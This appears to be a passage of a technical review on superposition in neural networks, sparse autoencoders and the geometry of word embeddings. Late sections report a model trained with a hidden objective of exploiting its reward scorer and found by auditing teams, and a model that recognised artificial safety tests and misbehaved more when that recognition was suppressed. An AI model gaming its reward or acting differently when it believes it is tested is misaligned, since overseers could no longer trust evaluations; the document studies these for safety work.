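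### Features that occur together

The calculations so far assume that features occur independently, but in real text they do not. A passage that mentions December is more likely than most to mention Christmas. Elhage and colleagues tested a few simple correlations. When two features always appeared together, the network gave them perpendicular directions if it had room and placed them side by side if it did not. With still less room, it stored only their sum. Features that never appeared together pointed in opposite directions.

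Correlations between features also make their arrangement more reproducible. *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) trained ten networks for each type of correlation and compared the angles between their feature directions. With six features in two dimensions, the average correlation between two networks' angles was 0.18 for independent inputs, 0.47 for inputs correlated in pairs and 0.92 for inputs with a global pattern of correlation. Independent features are interchangeable, so chance mostly determines which of them end up as neighbours.

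Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026), in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, replaced the made-up features with words from Wikipedia. Each input records which of 10,000 common words appear in a block of 20 consecutive lines or paragraphs. The network is the same, and the experimenters still know the true features, but the correlations between them now come from natural text.

Prieto and colleagues found that interference can help. Suppose two words always appear together, and the network stores both in one dimension with W = (1/√2, 1/√2). Each output then gets half its value from its own word and half from the other word, and both are exactly right, so the ReLU doesn't need to remove the interference. This solution also needs smaller weights, with squares that add up to 1, compared with 2 for the solution W = (1, −1). In general, the squared weights add up to the number of dimensions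 when the network exploits correlations, and to roughly the number of stored features when it relies on the ReLU. Prieto and colleagues therefore expected solutions that exploit correlations under strong compression or weight decay.

An artificial test with 12 features, correlated as if around a ring, was consistent with the first part of this. With fewer than six dimensions, the network arranged the features in a circle that matched the correlations. With six to ten, it arranged them in the opposite pairs that Elhage and colleagues had seen. With twelve, each feature had its own dimension and the features no longer formed a circle.

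On the Wikipedia data, related words clustered together when the network had 200 dimensions. The clusters faded at 800 dimensions and returned when the researchers added weight decay. The twelve months formed a circle, as they do in language models, because each month appears most often with the months next to it. "Christmas" lay near "December", and the network recovered "Christmas" better when the input contained both words. The clearest evidence that related words help comes from "Beatles", which the network almost completely failed to recover when it was the only word in the input. In 81% of real passages that mentioned the Beatles, related words such as the band members' surnames improved the reconstruction.

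However, the older mechanism is still common. In a network with 800 dimensions, Prieto and colleagues found that a linear decoder could recover the 522 most frequent words reasonably well. Another 4,073 could be recovered only with a nonlinear decoder, and the remaining 5,405 fell into neither group. They do not have a complete theory of when each mechanism dominates. Their network also reconstructs lists of words and ignores word order, so it resembles a language model more in its data than in its task.

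Features can form a circle without being correlated. The networks in the previous section arranged numbers in circles because their computations required cosines and sines, although no number appeared more often with its neighbours than with others. In another example, Prieto and colleagues trained a network to give the direction from one American city to another. It learned a map, from which linear probes read the positions of held-out cities with an R² of 0.98. Keeping only the map coordinates and averaging away the other dimensions, which made up over 90% of the total, lowered accuracy from 98% to 93%. Removing the coordinates instead lowered it to 22%. An interpretability researcher who finds a circle should therefore check whether its features occur together in the data before attributing it to superposition.

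### Computing with shared neurons

A network that only stores and retrieves features omits most of what a real network does. Elhage and colleagues therefore also trained a network to compute the absolute value of each feature, with inputs between −1 and 1. The hidden layer now has a ReLU too, so individual neurons matter:

h = ReLU(W₁x)

y′ = ReLU(W₂h + b)

The obvious way to compute a feature's absolute value uses two neurons, since |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). A network with three features and six neurons learned exactly this method. The next experiment used 100 features of decreasing importance but only 40 neurons, enough for 20 features by the obvious method. When features were active at least 30% of the time, each neuron responded to a single feature. At 10%, a few neurons began to respond to several. At 0.1%, all of them responded to many features, and the network still computed useful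 approximations of the absolute values.

The researchers worked out how two features could share neurons in one network. One neuron receives 2x₁ − ½x₂ and sends half of its activation to the first output and twice its activation to the second. If x₂ = −1 and x₁ = 0, the neuron's activation is ½, so the second output correctly receives 1 and the first receives an unwanted ¼. If x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0, the activation is 2, so the first output correctly receives 1 but the second receives an unwanted 4. A second neuron strongly suppresses the second output in this case, and the final ReLU turns the resulting negative number into zero. This arrangement concentrates the interference in the second output, where the network can remove it.

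At intermediate sparsity, neurons dedicated to important features coexisted with neurons that mixed many minor ones. Some neurons responded most strongly to one feature and weakly to others. The toy model accounts for both patterns, but researchers had already seen them in real networks, so it did not predict them. Elhage and colleagues suggested that real networks might be noisy imitations of much larger networks in which every feature has its own neuron.

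The experiment does not establish how much computation a network can do in superposition. The loss cannot measure this, because changing the sparsity changes the task, and losses on different tasks are not comparable. Absolute value is also an unusually convenient function, since each output depends on just one input. Most interesting computations combine features, as when a language model uses both a country and the word "capital" to name a city. A method that works because features are seldom active together may do badly when two features must be active together to produce an answer. Elhage and colleagues asked whether absolute value was representative and which kinds of computation superposition permits.

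The toy model is useful for checking interpretability methods because researchers know its features. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025), for example, describes a method for splitting a network's weights into separate mechanisms and tests it on the storage version of the model. The method should find one mechanism for each feature, consisting of that feature's column of W. A method that fails this test is unlikely to work on a language model, but one that passes may still fail there.

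### Does superposition explain scaling laws?

Larger language models make better predictions, and part of their loss falls as a power of model size, a pattern called a scaling law. Liu, Liu and Gore (2025), in *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, used the toy model to propose an explanation. They gave it 10,240 features, some more frequent than others, and varied the width m from 8 to 1,024. They controlled the amount of superposition with weight decay. Ordinary weight decay left only the most frequent features in the network, while a reversed form, which pushes every feature's vector towards length 1, made the network represent all of them.

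With little superposition, the loss comes from the features that the network leaves out. If the frequency of the i-th most common feature is proportional to 1/i^α, with α above 1, then the total frequency of the features beyond the first m falls roughly as 1/m^(α−1). For α = 1.2, doubling the width reduces the loss by only about 13%. The loss follows a power law only if the feature frequencies do.

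With strong superposition, the loss comes from interference. When a network packs many vectors of length 1 into m dimensions, their average squared overlap cannot be much less than 1/m. Squared overlaps determine the error, so the loss should be proportional to 1/m, and doubling the width m should halve it. Liu and colleagues fitted the loss to 1/m^a and obtained exponents a of 1.01, 1.0 and 0.89 for three very different distributions of feature frequencies. They did not solve the model, and they gave only a heuristic explanation for their observation that the exponent rises above 1 when the frequencies are very uneven.

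They then turned to four families of open language models, OPT, GPT-2, Qwen2.5 and Pythia, with about 100 million to 70 billion weights. They treated each token in the vocabulary as a feature and took its direction from the matrix that converts the model's final activations into predictions. The mean squared overlap between these directions fell roughly as 1/m. The group also measured the models' losses on four collections of text and fitted

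L = C/m^a + constant

where the constant covers the part of the loss that does not depend on model size, such as the unpredictability of language. The fit gave a = 0.91 ± 0.04. For the Chinchilla models, which DeepMind used to study scaling, Liu and colleagues converted a published exponent for model size into one for width and obtained 0.88 ± 0.06.

Both values are close to 1, though each is about two margins of error below it. It is impressive that a simple geometric argument comes this close to a number measured in real language models, since most predictions from the toy model concern only the shape of a result. But the overlaps are weak evidence because, as Guo and colleagues point out, randomly chosen directions also have a mean squared overlap of 1/m. The overlaps show that the output matrix has no wasteful clustering, but not that interference causes the loss.

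The exponent has other possible explanations. Wider language models usually have more layers, and some of the improvement must come from those layers. Liu and colleagues assume that the loss due to limited depth falls at about the same rate as the loss due to limited width, but they did not measure the two separately. In a different toy model they cite, many parts of the network perform the same task and their errors average out, which gives the same 1/m relationship. They also cannot say why language models should have strong superposition. Their toy model needed reversed weight decay to guarantee it, which language models do not need.

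A more direct test would be to train language models of the same width and depth with different amounts of superposition and compare their losses. Liu and colleagues mention nGPT, a design that fixes the length of its internal vectors and trains faster than standard models, but it differs from them in several ways.

If superposition lets a smaller model perform like a larger one, developers have a reason to encourage it, which would make individual neurons even harder to interpret. In the toy model, a penalty on hidden activations removes superposition but raises the loss, and Elhage and colleagues expected the increase to be large in language models. They described an alternative, which was to leave the network unchanged and search its activations after training for the directions that represent features. Sparse autoencoders are the main tool for that search.

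## Sparse autoencoders as the test of superposition in practice, from 2023

If a network packs more features into its activations than they have dimensions, each activation vector should be a sum of a few directions from a long list. Recovering such a list from examples is a problem statisticians call dictionary learning. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) trained on the network's recorded activations solves it approximately. Lee Sharkey and colleagues tried this in 2022 on artificial activations with known features, and in 2023 several groups applied it to language models.

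### What the training objective assumes

An SAE turns an activation vector x into a much longer list of numbers, z, and then tries to rebuild x from them:

z = ReLU(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + b_dec

Each entry of z is called a latent, and dⱼ is the direction that latent j contributes. An SAE often has 16 to 64 times as many latents as x has dimensions. The standard loss is

L = average of ‖x − x̂‖² + λ(|z₁| + |z₂| + …)

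The squared error rests on the assumption that activations are sums of fixed directions, and Lampinen and colleagues pointed out that it favours high-variance features. The second term, the sparsity penalty, rests on the assumption that the description with the least total activation is correct. Neither term depends on how the language model later uses x.

In the toy model that stored two features in one dimension, an SAE with the directions +1 and −1 can recover a feature from the single hidden value, h, when only that feature is active. When both are active, the SAE fails just as the toy model's own output does, because interference has already destroyed the information.

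The penalty also distorts values that the SAE could otherwise recover. For a single active latent whose direction has length 1, the loss is (h − z)² + λz, which is lowest at z = h − λ/2. With λ = 0.1, a feature of strength 0.8 comes out as 0.75. Several later designs therefore limit the number of active latents instead. TopK SAEs keep the k largest latents for each input, and BatchTopK SAEs keep an average of k over a batch. JumpReLU SAEs learn a threshold for each latent and set the latent to zero below it.

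### From 512 neurons to a production model

In 2023, Anthropic reported on a small transformer in which one neuron responded to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. An SAE split the model's 512-neuron layer into more than 4,000 features, including ones for DNA sequences, legal language and Hebrew. A human rater who did not know which were which found the features much easier to interpret than the neurons. Artificially activating a feature also changed the model's output in the expected way. Anthropic concluded that the next main obstacle to interpreting large models was "engineering rather than science".

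*Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) applied the same idea to Pythia-70M. Both groups used a language model to write a description of each feature from text that activated it, then measured how well the description predicted the feature's activity on other text. The Pythia features scored higher than the baselines, but scores dropped considerably when the test used only random passages and excluded those that activated a feature most strongly.

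In 2024, Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic trained SAEs with up to about 34 million latents on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model. *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt, 2026), which set out to replicate their results, describes features for the Golden Gate Bridge, errors in code and sycophantic praise. When the Anthropic researchers set a "transit infrastructure" feature to five times its maximum, the model, which had advised walking to a nearby shop, advised walking across the bridge to get there. The team thought that even the largest SAE was orders of magnitude short of a complete list of the model's features. OpenAI trained SAEs on GPT-4, and Google DeepMind released Gemma Scope, a large open collection of SAEs for its Gemma 2 models.

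### How a general latent acquires exceptions

Suppose a language model represents the features "starts with S" and "is the word 'snake'" as two perpendicular directions, f₁ and f₂, each of length 1. The activation for "sun" is f₁, and the activation for "snake" is f₁ + f₂. An ideal SAE has one latent for each feature. But an SAE can reconstruct both activations equally well if the second latent contributes f₁ + f₂ and the first stays off for "snake".

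| Word | Latents in the ideal SAE | Latents in the alternative |
|---|---|---|
| sun | 1, 0 | 1, 0 |
| snake | 1, 1 | 0, 1 |

The alternative has a lower sparsity penalty. Someone who inspects the first latent sees it respond to word after word that starts with S and labels it accordingly, although it is silent for "snake". Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, named this feature absorption and proved that the loss favours it. They let the first latent read the direction f₁ − δf₂ and the second contribute f₂ + δf₁, where δ runs from 0 (no absorption) to 1 (full absorption). For "snake", the latents are then 1 − δ and 1, and the reconstruction is

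(1 − δ)f₁ + (f₂ + δf₁) = f₁ + f₂

whatever the value of δ. If p₁₀ is the probability that the first feature occurs alone and p₁₁ the probability that both occur, the average total activation is

p₁₀ + p₁₁(2 − δ)

which falls steadily as δ rises. With p₁₀ = 0.20 and p₁₁ = 0.05, it falls from 0.30 to 0.25. The proof lets the second direction grow longer than 1. If training keeps every direction at length 1, as many SAEs do, the second latent has to rise to 1.41 to compensate, but that is still less than the total of 2 for separate latents.

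Chanin and colleagues confirmed this by training an SAE with four latents on four perpendicular features in 50 dimensions. The SAE recovered all four perfectly when they occurred independently. When one feature occurred only together with another, the SAE absorbed the more general feature and left the two unrelated ones intact. Absorption also occurred without a strict hierarchy. When the specific feature appeared without the general one 5% of the time, the activation of the general feature's latent still dropped from 1 to 0.67 whenever both were present.

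They found the same pattern in Gemma 2 2B. In one Gemma Scope SAE, a latent appeared to detect words starting with S but stayed off for "short", while a separate latent was active. The "short" latent's direction had only about a fifth as large a component along the "starts with S" direction as the first latent's did, but the "short" latent was about five times as active, so it contributed about as much along that direction. Switching it off damaged the model's ability to name the first letter. After they removed the "starts with S" component from its direction, switching it off had little effect.

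Absorption occurred in every SAE tested, including hundreds of public ones, and was worse in wider and sparser SAEs. Designs such as TopK do not avoid it, because limiting the number of active latents also rewards using one latent where two would be accurate. In safety work, a latent labelled "deception" could activate correctly on every example a researcher checks but fail to activate in a particular kind of case that matters.

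### What happens when the dictionary is too small

Making the SAE narrower reduces absorption but causes a different error. Suppose there is room for only one latent for the two features above, and it reads and writes the same direction, cos θ f₁ + sin θ f₂. At θ = 0 it represents "starts with S" alone. The squared error is sin²θ for a word like "sun" and 1 − sin 2θ for "snake", so with the same probabilities as before, the average is

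0.20 sin²θ + 0.05(1 − sin 2θ)

This equals 0.050 at θ = 0 but reaches its minimum of 0.038 at about 13°, where the latent contains about a quarter as much of "snake" as of "starts with S". Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025), in *Feature Hedging*, found the same proportion when they trained a one-latent SAE on features with these probabilities. They call this hedging because the SAE represents both features badly instead of one well. Hedging also occurs without a hierarchy if the features are correlated. Positive correlation mixes some of the missing feature into the latent, and negative correlation mixes in some of its opposite. A stronger sparsity penalty can prevent hedging only for some positively correlated features.

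This led the group to predict that, if existing latents in a language model's SAE contain parts of features that have no latent of their own, adding latents should remove those parts from the existing ones. They trained SAEs on Gemma 2 2B, added 64 latents to each, and continued training. They then measured how far the old latents' directions had moved along the new latents' directions, compared with movement along random directions. Hedging appeared at every width from 128 to 65,536 latents and was much stronger at 4,096 and below. In one SAE, they added a single latent, which learned to respond to style sheets in web pages. The old latent that changed most along the new latent's direction responded to the HTML attribute "rel", which web pages use mainly to link style sheets.

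The researchers used a toy model to find an error in SAEs, and their explanation of the error predicted a change that they then measured in real SAEs. They suspect that hedging is one of the main reasons SAEs perform worse than supervised methods, but they did not show how much of the difference it explains.

### Nested dictionaries

Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, changed the loss to prevent absorption. They order the latents and require several groups of them, each containing the previous one, to reconstruct the activation on their own:

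L = Σₘ ‖x − x̂ₘ‖²

where x̂ₘ uses only the first m latents. In the example, let the smallest group contain just the latent for "starts with S". If that latent stays off for "snake", the squared error in the smallest group rises from 1 to 2, which costs much more than the sparsity penalty usually saves. General features therefore tend to occupy the early latents and remain active when a more specific latent is active too.

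The group compared this design with BatchTopK on Gemma 2 2B. Each SAE had about 65,000 latents, with an average of 40 active at a time.

| | BatchTopK | Matryoshka |
|---|---|---|
| Absorption rate on first letters | 0.49 | 0.05 |
| Latents needed per first letter | about 3 | about 1 |
| Share of variance reconstructed | 72% | 70% |
| Training time | standard | about 50% longer |

Matryoshka SAEs were also better at isolating concepts, so removing one affected others less. Most of their scores held steady or improved as the dictionary grew, while those of other designs often got worse. The evaluations came from *SAEBench* (2025), which had extended the original measure of absorption to include partial cases.

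But the smallest group of latents is itself a very narrow SAE, so it hedges. The formal argument for Matryoshka SAEs in *HiPACE* (2026) has to assume that the first latent lines up with the general feature, but in the calculation above, the direction with the lowest error was 13° away from it. Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso noticed that absorption subtracts the specific feature from the general latent's encoder direction while hedging adds it, so they gave the smaller groups less weight in the loss to balance the two errors. With a weight of 0.25 in a toy model with one general and three specific features, the errors almost cancelled.

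On Gemma 2 2B, giving each group about 0.75 times the weight of the next larger one improved several scores over the ordinary and Matryoshka designs. Heavier weights scored better on one measure of how well an SAE isolates concepts, and the researchers could not explain why. A single set of weights cannot cancel the errors for every feature, because features differ in how often they occur together.

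### Does an SAE find the features the network uses?

Debates about SAEs often conflate three claims: that networks store features in superposition, that SAEs recover the features a network uses, and that the results help with safety work. An SAE's failure is little evidence for or against superposition. The absorption experiment had four features in 50 dimensions, so nothing was in superposition, and the SAE still got two of them wrong. A successful SAE doesn't establish superposition either. A single feature that can be positive or negative, such as temperature relative to freezing, would produce the same two latents, with directions +1 and −1, as the two features that shared one dimension. The output matrices of language models provide more direct evidence, because they fit directions for tens of thousands of tokens into a few thousand dimensions.

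It is much less certain whether SAEs recover a network's features. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) compared SAEs trained on Pythia models of many sizes with SAEs trained on copies of those models with random weights. In many settings, the two kinds of SAE scored similarly on reconstruction and on automatically written descriptions of their latents. Particular latents, especially abstract ones, may still differ between trained and random networks.

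Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, directly tested whether SAEs recover features, using 3,200 artificial features in 100 dimensions, with 20 active on average. They gave the SAEs the correct number of latents and the correct sparsity. When some features were much more common than others, as in real text, four SAE designs each reconstructed about 71% of the variance. TopK recovered 43% of the features, while the other three recovered only 7–9%, mostly the most frequent ones.

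The test was hard because the features interfered with each other. Two random directions in 100 dimensions typically overlap by about 0.1, so 19 other active features add noise of roughly 0.4 to a signal of about 1. However, TopK recovered 99.9% of the features when all were equally common, so the data contained enough information to find them. BatchTopK found three of the 3,200 features in the same data while reconstructing about two thirds of the variance. A sparse autoencoder can therefore reconstruct data well with an almost entirely wrong dictionary.

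The group then compared ordinary SAEs on Gemma 2 2B with versions in which either the directions or the rules for activating latents stayed at or near their random starting values.

| Score | Partly random SAEs | Fully trained SAEs |
|---|---|---|
| Share of variance reconstructed | 0.79 | 0.85 |
| Quality of automatic descriptions | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Detecting concepts with few latents | 0.69 | 0.72 |
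| Editing specific facts | 0.73 | 0.72 |

The strongest of these versions is only partly random. It let each direction move until its cosine similarity with the starting direction fell to 0.8, an angle of 37°. At that limit, the learned component perpendicular to the starting direction is 0.6 times as long as the whole direction. With more than 70,000 latents, such adjustments can have a large combined effect. Korznikov and colleagues suggest that ordinary SAEs may do something similar and train in the lazy regime. If so, the theory of lazy training would apply to SAEs as well as to the networks they are used to study.

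Some features are not single directions. Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso cite work by Engels and colleagues that found features like this in language models, such as the months arranged in a circle. An SAE could describe the circle with latents for its two axes, but a month at angle φ would then need a total activation of |cos φ| + |sin φ|, which is between 1 and 1.41. With a separate latent for each month, the total is always 1. The sparsity penalty therefore favours twelve latents that look unrelated, and the circle can be seen only by comparing their directions.

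Joshi, Mueller and colleagues argue in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* that training an SAE yields one set of sparse directions that reconstructs the activations well, but does not rule out others. A good description of a latent predicts when it is active but not what it does in the network. To learn what it does, researchers have to change the latent and observe the effect, as Chanin and colleagues did for "short". Even then, the result holds only for the inputs they tested.

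### Comparisons with probes and attempts at steering

An SAE could be useful even if its latents only roughly approximate a network's features. In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested this on the practical task of detecting harmful requests to a version of Gemma 2 with 9 billion weights. They compared classifiers built on SAE latents with the obvious alternative, a linear probe. They expected SAEs to have an advantage on unfamiliar requests, because a classifier that relies on a few meaningful latents should be less likely to pick up accidental patterns in its training data. They trained the classifiers on about 4,000 requests and tested them on 3,850 from different sources. Some of the test requests were disguised with jailbreaks (wordings designed to get past a model's safeguards) that were not in the training data.

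The linear probes were nearly perfect, even on the unfamiliar requests. A classifier using a single latent could not fit even the training data. With about 20 latents, it did well on requests like those in training but distinctly worse on the new ones. Fine-tuning the SAEs on chat data closed only about half the gap. Linear probes also did worse when given the SAE's reconstruction instead of the original activations, so the SAE had discarded relevant information. These results do not show why the latents fell short. Perhaps the model has no single feature for harmful intent, and the probe combines many features that the SAE represents correctly.

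The comparison was slightly unfair to SAEs, which had helped the team discover that formatting, such as a closing bracket, distinguished harmful from harmless examples. The probes then benefited from the cleaned data. But in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) found such accidental patterns about as well with simple methods. Adding SAE-based classifiers to a collection of ordinary ones also did not consistently improve results. In a forum post, *takeaways from our recent work on sae probing*, they described how promising results for SAEs repeatedly disappeared once they found a strong enough alternative. The DeepMind team reduced its research on SAEs and suggested monitoring deployed models with linear probes, which take little compute.

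Steering has been unreliable too. Ronge and colleagues used public SAEs for Llama 3.1 and reproduced Anthropic's basic demonstrations, in which activating a feature pushes the output towards its topic. But success depended heavily on the layer, the context and how strongly they activated the feature, and they had difficulty distinguishing features with similar themes. They used a much smaller model and different SAEs, so their results do not refute those on Claude 3 Sonnet. But they do show that a successful demonstration is a poor guide to how a feature will behave elsewhere, which matters to anyone relying on it for control.

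### Searching for problems nobody has named

A probe needs labelled examples, so researchers can only train one for a concept they already have in mind. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026), in *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns*, argue that the difference between known and unknown concepts explains much of the disagreement about SAEs. They say the negative results mostly concern known concepts, such as harmful intent, whereas SAEs are better suited to discovering unknown ones. Smith and colleagues still expected SAEs to be useful for exploring unexplained failures.

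Auditing a model before release is such a task, because the investigators do not know what is wrong, if anything. In 2025, Anthropic researchers trained a language model to pursue the hidden objective of exploiting flaws in the system that scored its answers, then asked four teams to find out what was unusual about it. Three succeeded, using SAEs among other techniques. This is better evidence that SAEs are useful than a reconstruction score is. However, the researchers also found that searching the training data by meaning was a strong alternative, so the audit did not require SAEs.

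Because of the errors described above, an inactive latent is less informative in such uses than an active one. If a latent labelled "concealment" is active while a model answers, investigators have a lead that they can confirm or reject by other means. They learn little if it is inactive, because another latent may have absorbed the feature in that context or the dictionary may never have included it.

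Transcoders, which descend from SAEs, learn sparse features that approximate a layer's computation rather than reconstruct one set of activations. The Anthropic group that traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59 used a version that spans several layers. Crosscoders, another descendant of SAEs, learn features shared across layers or models, so researchers can use them to study what changed between two versions of a model.

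Anthropic also used SAEs to assess Claude Sonnet 4.5 before release. According to the system card, Anthropic's published safety report on the model, the interpretability team looked for features whose activity on tests of misbehaviour had increased over training. Several concerned fake or suspicious content, which suggested that the model had become better at recognising artificial tests. Suppressing some of the model's internal representations of being tested made it misbehave more often in some of those tests. These findings were useful to anyone relying on the tests, and they did not require a complete or correct dictionary of the model's features.

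## Word embeddings and the geometry of concepts in language models, 2025 and 2026

Researchers use sparse autoencoders to look for features in a trained network. For word embeddings, they can now calculate many of the features before training, using only counts of how often words appear near each other in the training text. These counts also help explain some of the shapes found inside language models, such as the circle formed by the months of the year.

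### A version of word2vec that can be solved

word2vec, which Mikolov and colleagues published in 2013, represents each word as a vector of perhaps a few hundred numbers. During training, it takes pairs of words that occur close together in a text and adjusts their vectors to increase the dot product. It also draws random pairs of words and adjusts their vectors to decrease it. If z is the dot product, the loss is log(1 + e^(−z)) for a pair from the text and log(1 + e^z) for a random pair.

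Levy and Goldberg showed in 2014 which dot products would be best if the vectors had as many dimensions as they needed. The answer is the pointwise mutual information, or PMI:

PMIᵢⱼ = log(Pᵢⱼ / PᵢPⱼ)

where Pᵢⱼ is the probability of finding words i and j together, and Pᵢ and Pⱼ are the frequencies of the individual words. But a few hundred dimensions are too few to match these values for tens of thousands of words, and Levy and Goldberg's result does not determine which compromise word2vec reaches.

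Karkada, Simon, Bahri and DeWeese answered this for a close approximation in *Closed-Form Training Dynamics Reveal Learned Features and Linear Structure in Word2Vec-like Models*. They replaced each logarithm in the loss with the first terms of its Taylor series around z = 0. Apart from constants, each pair of words then contributes

Pᵢⱼ(z²/4 − z) + PᵢPⱼ(z²/4 + z)

This is a parabola in z. Setting its slope to zero gives the best dot product for the pair:

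M*ᵢⱼ = (Pᵢⱼ − PᵢPⱼ) / ½(Pᵢⱼ + PᵢPⱼ)

M* compares the actual number of co-occurrences with the number expected by chance, much as PMI does, but it is always between −2 and 2.

| Co-occurrences compared with chance | M* | PMI |
|---|---|---|
| None | −2 | −∞ |
| One third as many | −1 | −1.10 |
| As many | 0 | 0 |
| Three times as many | 1 | 1.10 |
| 100 times as many | 1.96 | 4.61 |

The group also weighted the pairs so that common words do not dominate the loss. word2vec does something similar by randomly skipping frequent words. With these weights, the total loss is

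L = (g/4)‖WWᵀ − M*‖² + constant

where the rows of W are the word vectors and g is a constant. The authors call this a quadratic word embedding model.

The best W follows from a standard theorem about approximating matrices. An eigenvector v of M* gives every word a number, and its eigenvalue λ measures how strongly that pattern is present in the co-occurrence table. With d dimensions, the vector for word i is

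wᵢ = (√λ₁ v₁(i), √λ₂ v₂(i), …, √λ_d v_d(i))

up to a rotation, where λ₁ to λ_d are the d largest eigenvalues. In this model, "feature" therefore has an exact meaning. The features are the top eigenvectors of M*, and anyone with the text can compute them without training anything.

### One topic at a time

If the vectors start out very small, the model learns the eigenvectors one after another. The variance of the embeddings along eigenvector k follows the same S-shaped curve as a mode in a deep linear network, and takes a time of about

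τₖ = (1/λₖ) ln(λₖ/s₀²)

to grow from its starting value s₀² to λₖ, so the eigenvectors with the largest eigenvalues come first.

Karkada, Simon, Bahri and DeWeese did not need the assumptions that Saxe and colleagues made about the inputs and starting weights. They showed that tiny random vectors turn towards the top eigenvectors while still too small to affect the loss. Their derivation drops terms that become negligible for small starting vectors, and they left a fully rigorous proof to future work. Because the model learns the eigenvectors in order, stopping a large model's training early has the same effect as giving it fewer dimensions.

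The approximation and word2vec were both trained on 2 billion tokens of English Wikipedia, with a vocabulary of 10,000 words and 200-dimensional vectors. The predicted learning curves matched the approximation well, even though the real training used random batches and larger starting vectors. The leading features of both models corresponded to common topics on Wikipedia. The words closest to the first feature were personal names, those closest to the second concerned government, and those closest to the third concerned geography. By the hundredth feature, there was no recognisable theme.

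The table below compares the embeddings on a standard set of analogies and on two tests of word similarity. The last three rows come from factorizing a matrix without training. Positive PMI replaces negative PMI values with zero.

| Embeddings | Analogies completed | MEN similarity test | WordSim353 similarity test |
|---|---|---|---|
| word2vec | 68.0% | 0.744 | 0.698 |
| Quadratic model | 65.1% | 0.755 | 0.682 |
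| Factorized M* | 66.3% | 0.755 | 0.683 |
| Factorized positive PMI | 50.6% | 0.740 | 0.690 |
| Factorized PMI | 8.4% | 0.448 | 0.221 |

PMI does badly because it becomes enormous and negative for words that almost never occur together, so a least-squares fit uses most of its capacity on those pairs. M* avoids this problem, and building and factorizing it took about ten minutes on an inexpensive graphics card. Few solvable models come this close to a method that people used in practice. The quadratic model still differs from word2vec, which keeps two vectors for each word instead of one and whose features mix slightly during training.

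### Why king − man + woman gives queen

The features of M* do not correspond exactly to concepts such as gender. The difference between "went" and "going", for example, is spread over several eigenvectors, many of which concern history or change over time. For about 30 word pairs with the same relationship, the difference vectors behaved like a shared signal plus random noise. Adding dimensions first captured more of the signal and later added mostly noise. The best signal-to-noise ratio for a relationship roughly predicted how well the embeddings completed analogies of that kind.

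This describes analogies in trained embeddings but does not explain why text contains the shared signal. *Analogies Explained* (2019) derived the linear relationship from the idea that some words paraphrase combinations of others, with explicit error terms. *On the Emergence of Linear Analogies in Word Embeddings* (Korchinski, Bahri and colleagues, 2025) started instead from attributes that words have or lack, such as royal or male.

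In the simplest version of their model, each attribute of a word has the value 1 or −1. If two words have values a and b for an attribute of strength s, the attribute multiplies their chance of occurring together by 1 + sab. Words that share the attribute therefore occur together more often. The factors for different attributes multiply, so their logarithms add up, and each logarithm has the form

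log(1 + sab) = constant + βab, with β = ½ log((1 + s)/(1 − s))

A vector with one entry √β·a for each attribute reproduces the second term exactly. If we leave out the scale factors and list royalty first and gender second, "king" is (1, 1), "man" is (−1, 1) and "woman" is (−1, −1). Then king − man + woman is (1, −1), which is "queen".

The model also explains why taking the logarithm helps. For two attributes, the raw ratio Pᵢⱼ/PᵢPⱼ is

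(1 + s₁a₁b₁)(1 + s₂a₂b₂) = 1 + s₁a₁b₁ + s₂a₂b₂ + s₁s₂a₁a₂b₁b₂

The last term adds a dimension for the product of the two attributes. In that dimension, "king" and "woman" have the value 1, and "man" and "queen" have −1. "King" − "man" + "woman" therefore gives 3 instead of the −1 of "queen", so the analogy fails if this dimension is strong enough. On Wikipedia, embeddings based on the logarithm completed more analogies than those based on the raw ratio.

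Earlier researchers were puzzled to find that analogies survive the removal of every sentence that pairs the words in question, such as "king" with "queen". In the model, a vocabulary with eight attributes has 256 words and 65,536 pairs, and only 256 entries in the table link words that differ in gender alone. The remaining entries still reflect gender, because male and female words appear alongside different words. When Korchinski and colleagues set the entries for such pairs to zero in a table built from Wikipedia, accuracy fell very little.

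The theory mostly explains facts that were already known, and it assumes that attributes act independently. It does not handle words with several meanings, such as "bank", or attributes that form a hierarchy.

### From calendar statistics to a circle

Language models arrange the months in a circle, even though months have no obvious set of yes-or-no attributes. Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, traced this to a regularity in text. How often two months occur together, compared with chance, depends mainly on the interval between them, so the figure for January and March is about the same as for June and August. The researchers call this translation symmetry, because moving both months by the same amount hardly changes the figure.

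We can derive the circle in a few steps. Number the months from 0 to 11, and let C(m) be the value of M* for two months that are m apart. Now give month j the value cos(30°nj), a wave that repeats n times a year. Multiplying this wave by the table gives

Σⱼ C(i − j) cos(30°nj) = λₙ cos(30°ni)

where λₙ is the sum of C(m) cos(30°nm) over all twelve intervals. The result is the same wave multiplied by a number, so the wave is an eigenvector of the table. The sine wave of the same frequency is another, with the same λₙ. With enough dimensions, the vector for month i, measured from the average of the months, is therefore proportional to

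(√λ₁ cos 30°i, √λ₁ sin 30°i, √λ₂ cos 60°i, √λ₂ sin 60°i, …)

The first two entries place the months around a circle, 30° apart.

How strong the other waves are depends on how quickly C falls with the interval. In Wikipedia, the fall is close to exponential. Karkada and colleagues use units in which a year has length 2, so a width of σ = 0.5 means that the association shrinks by a factor of e, about 2.7, every three months. The amplitude of the wave with frequency n is then proportional to 1/√(1 + (πσn)²):

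| Cycles per year | (πσn)² | Amplitude compared with the first |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.47 | 1 |
| 2 | 9.87 | 0.56 |
| 3 | 22.2 | 0.39 |

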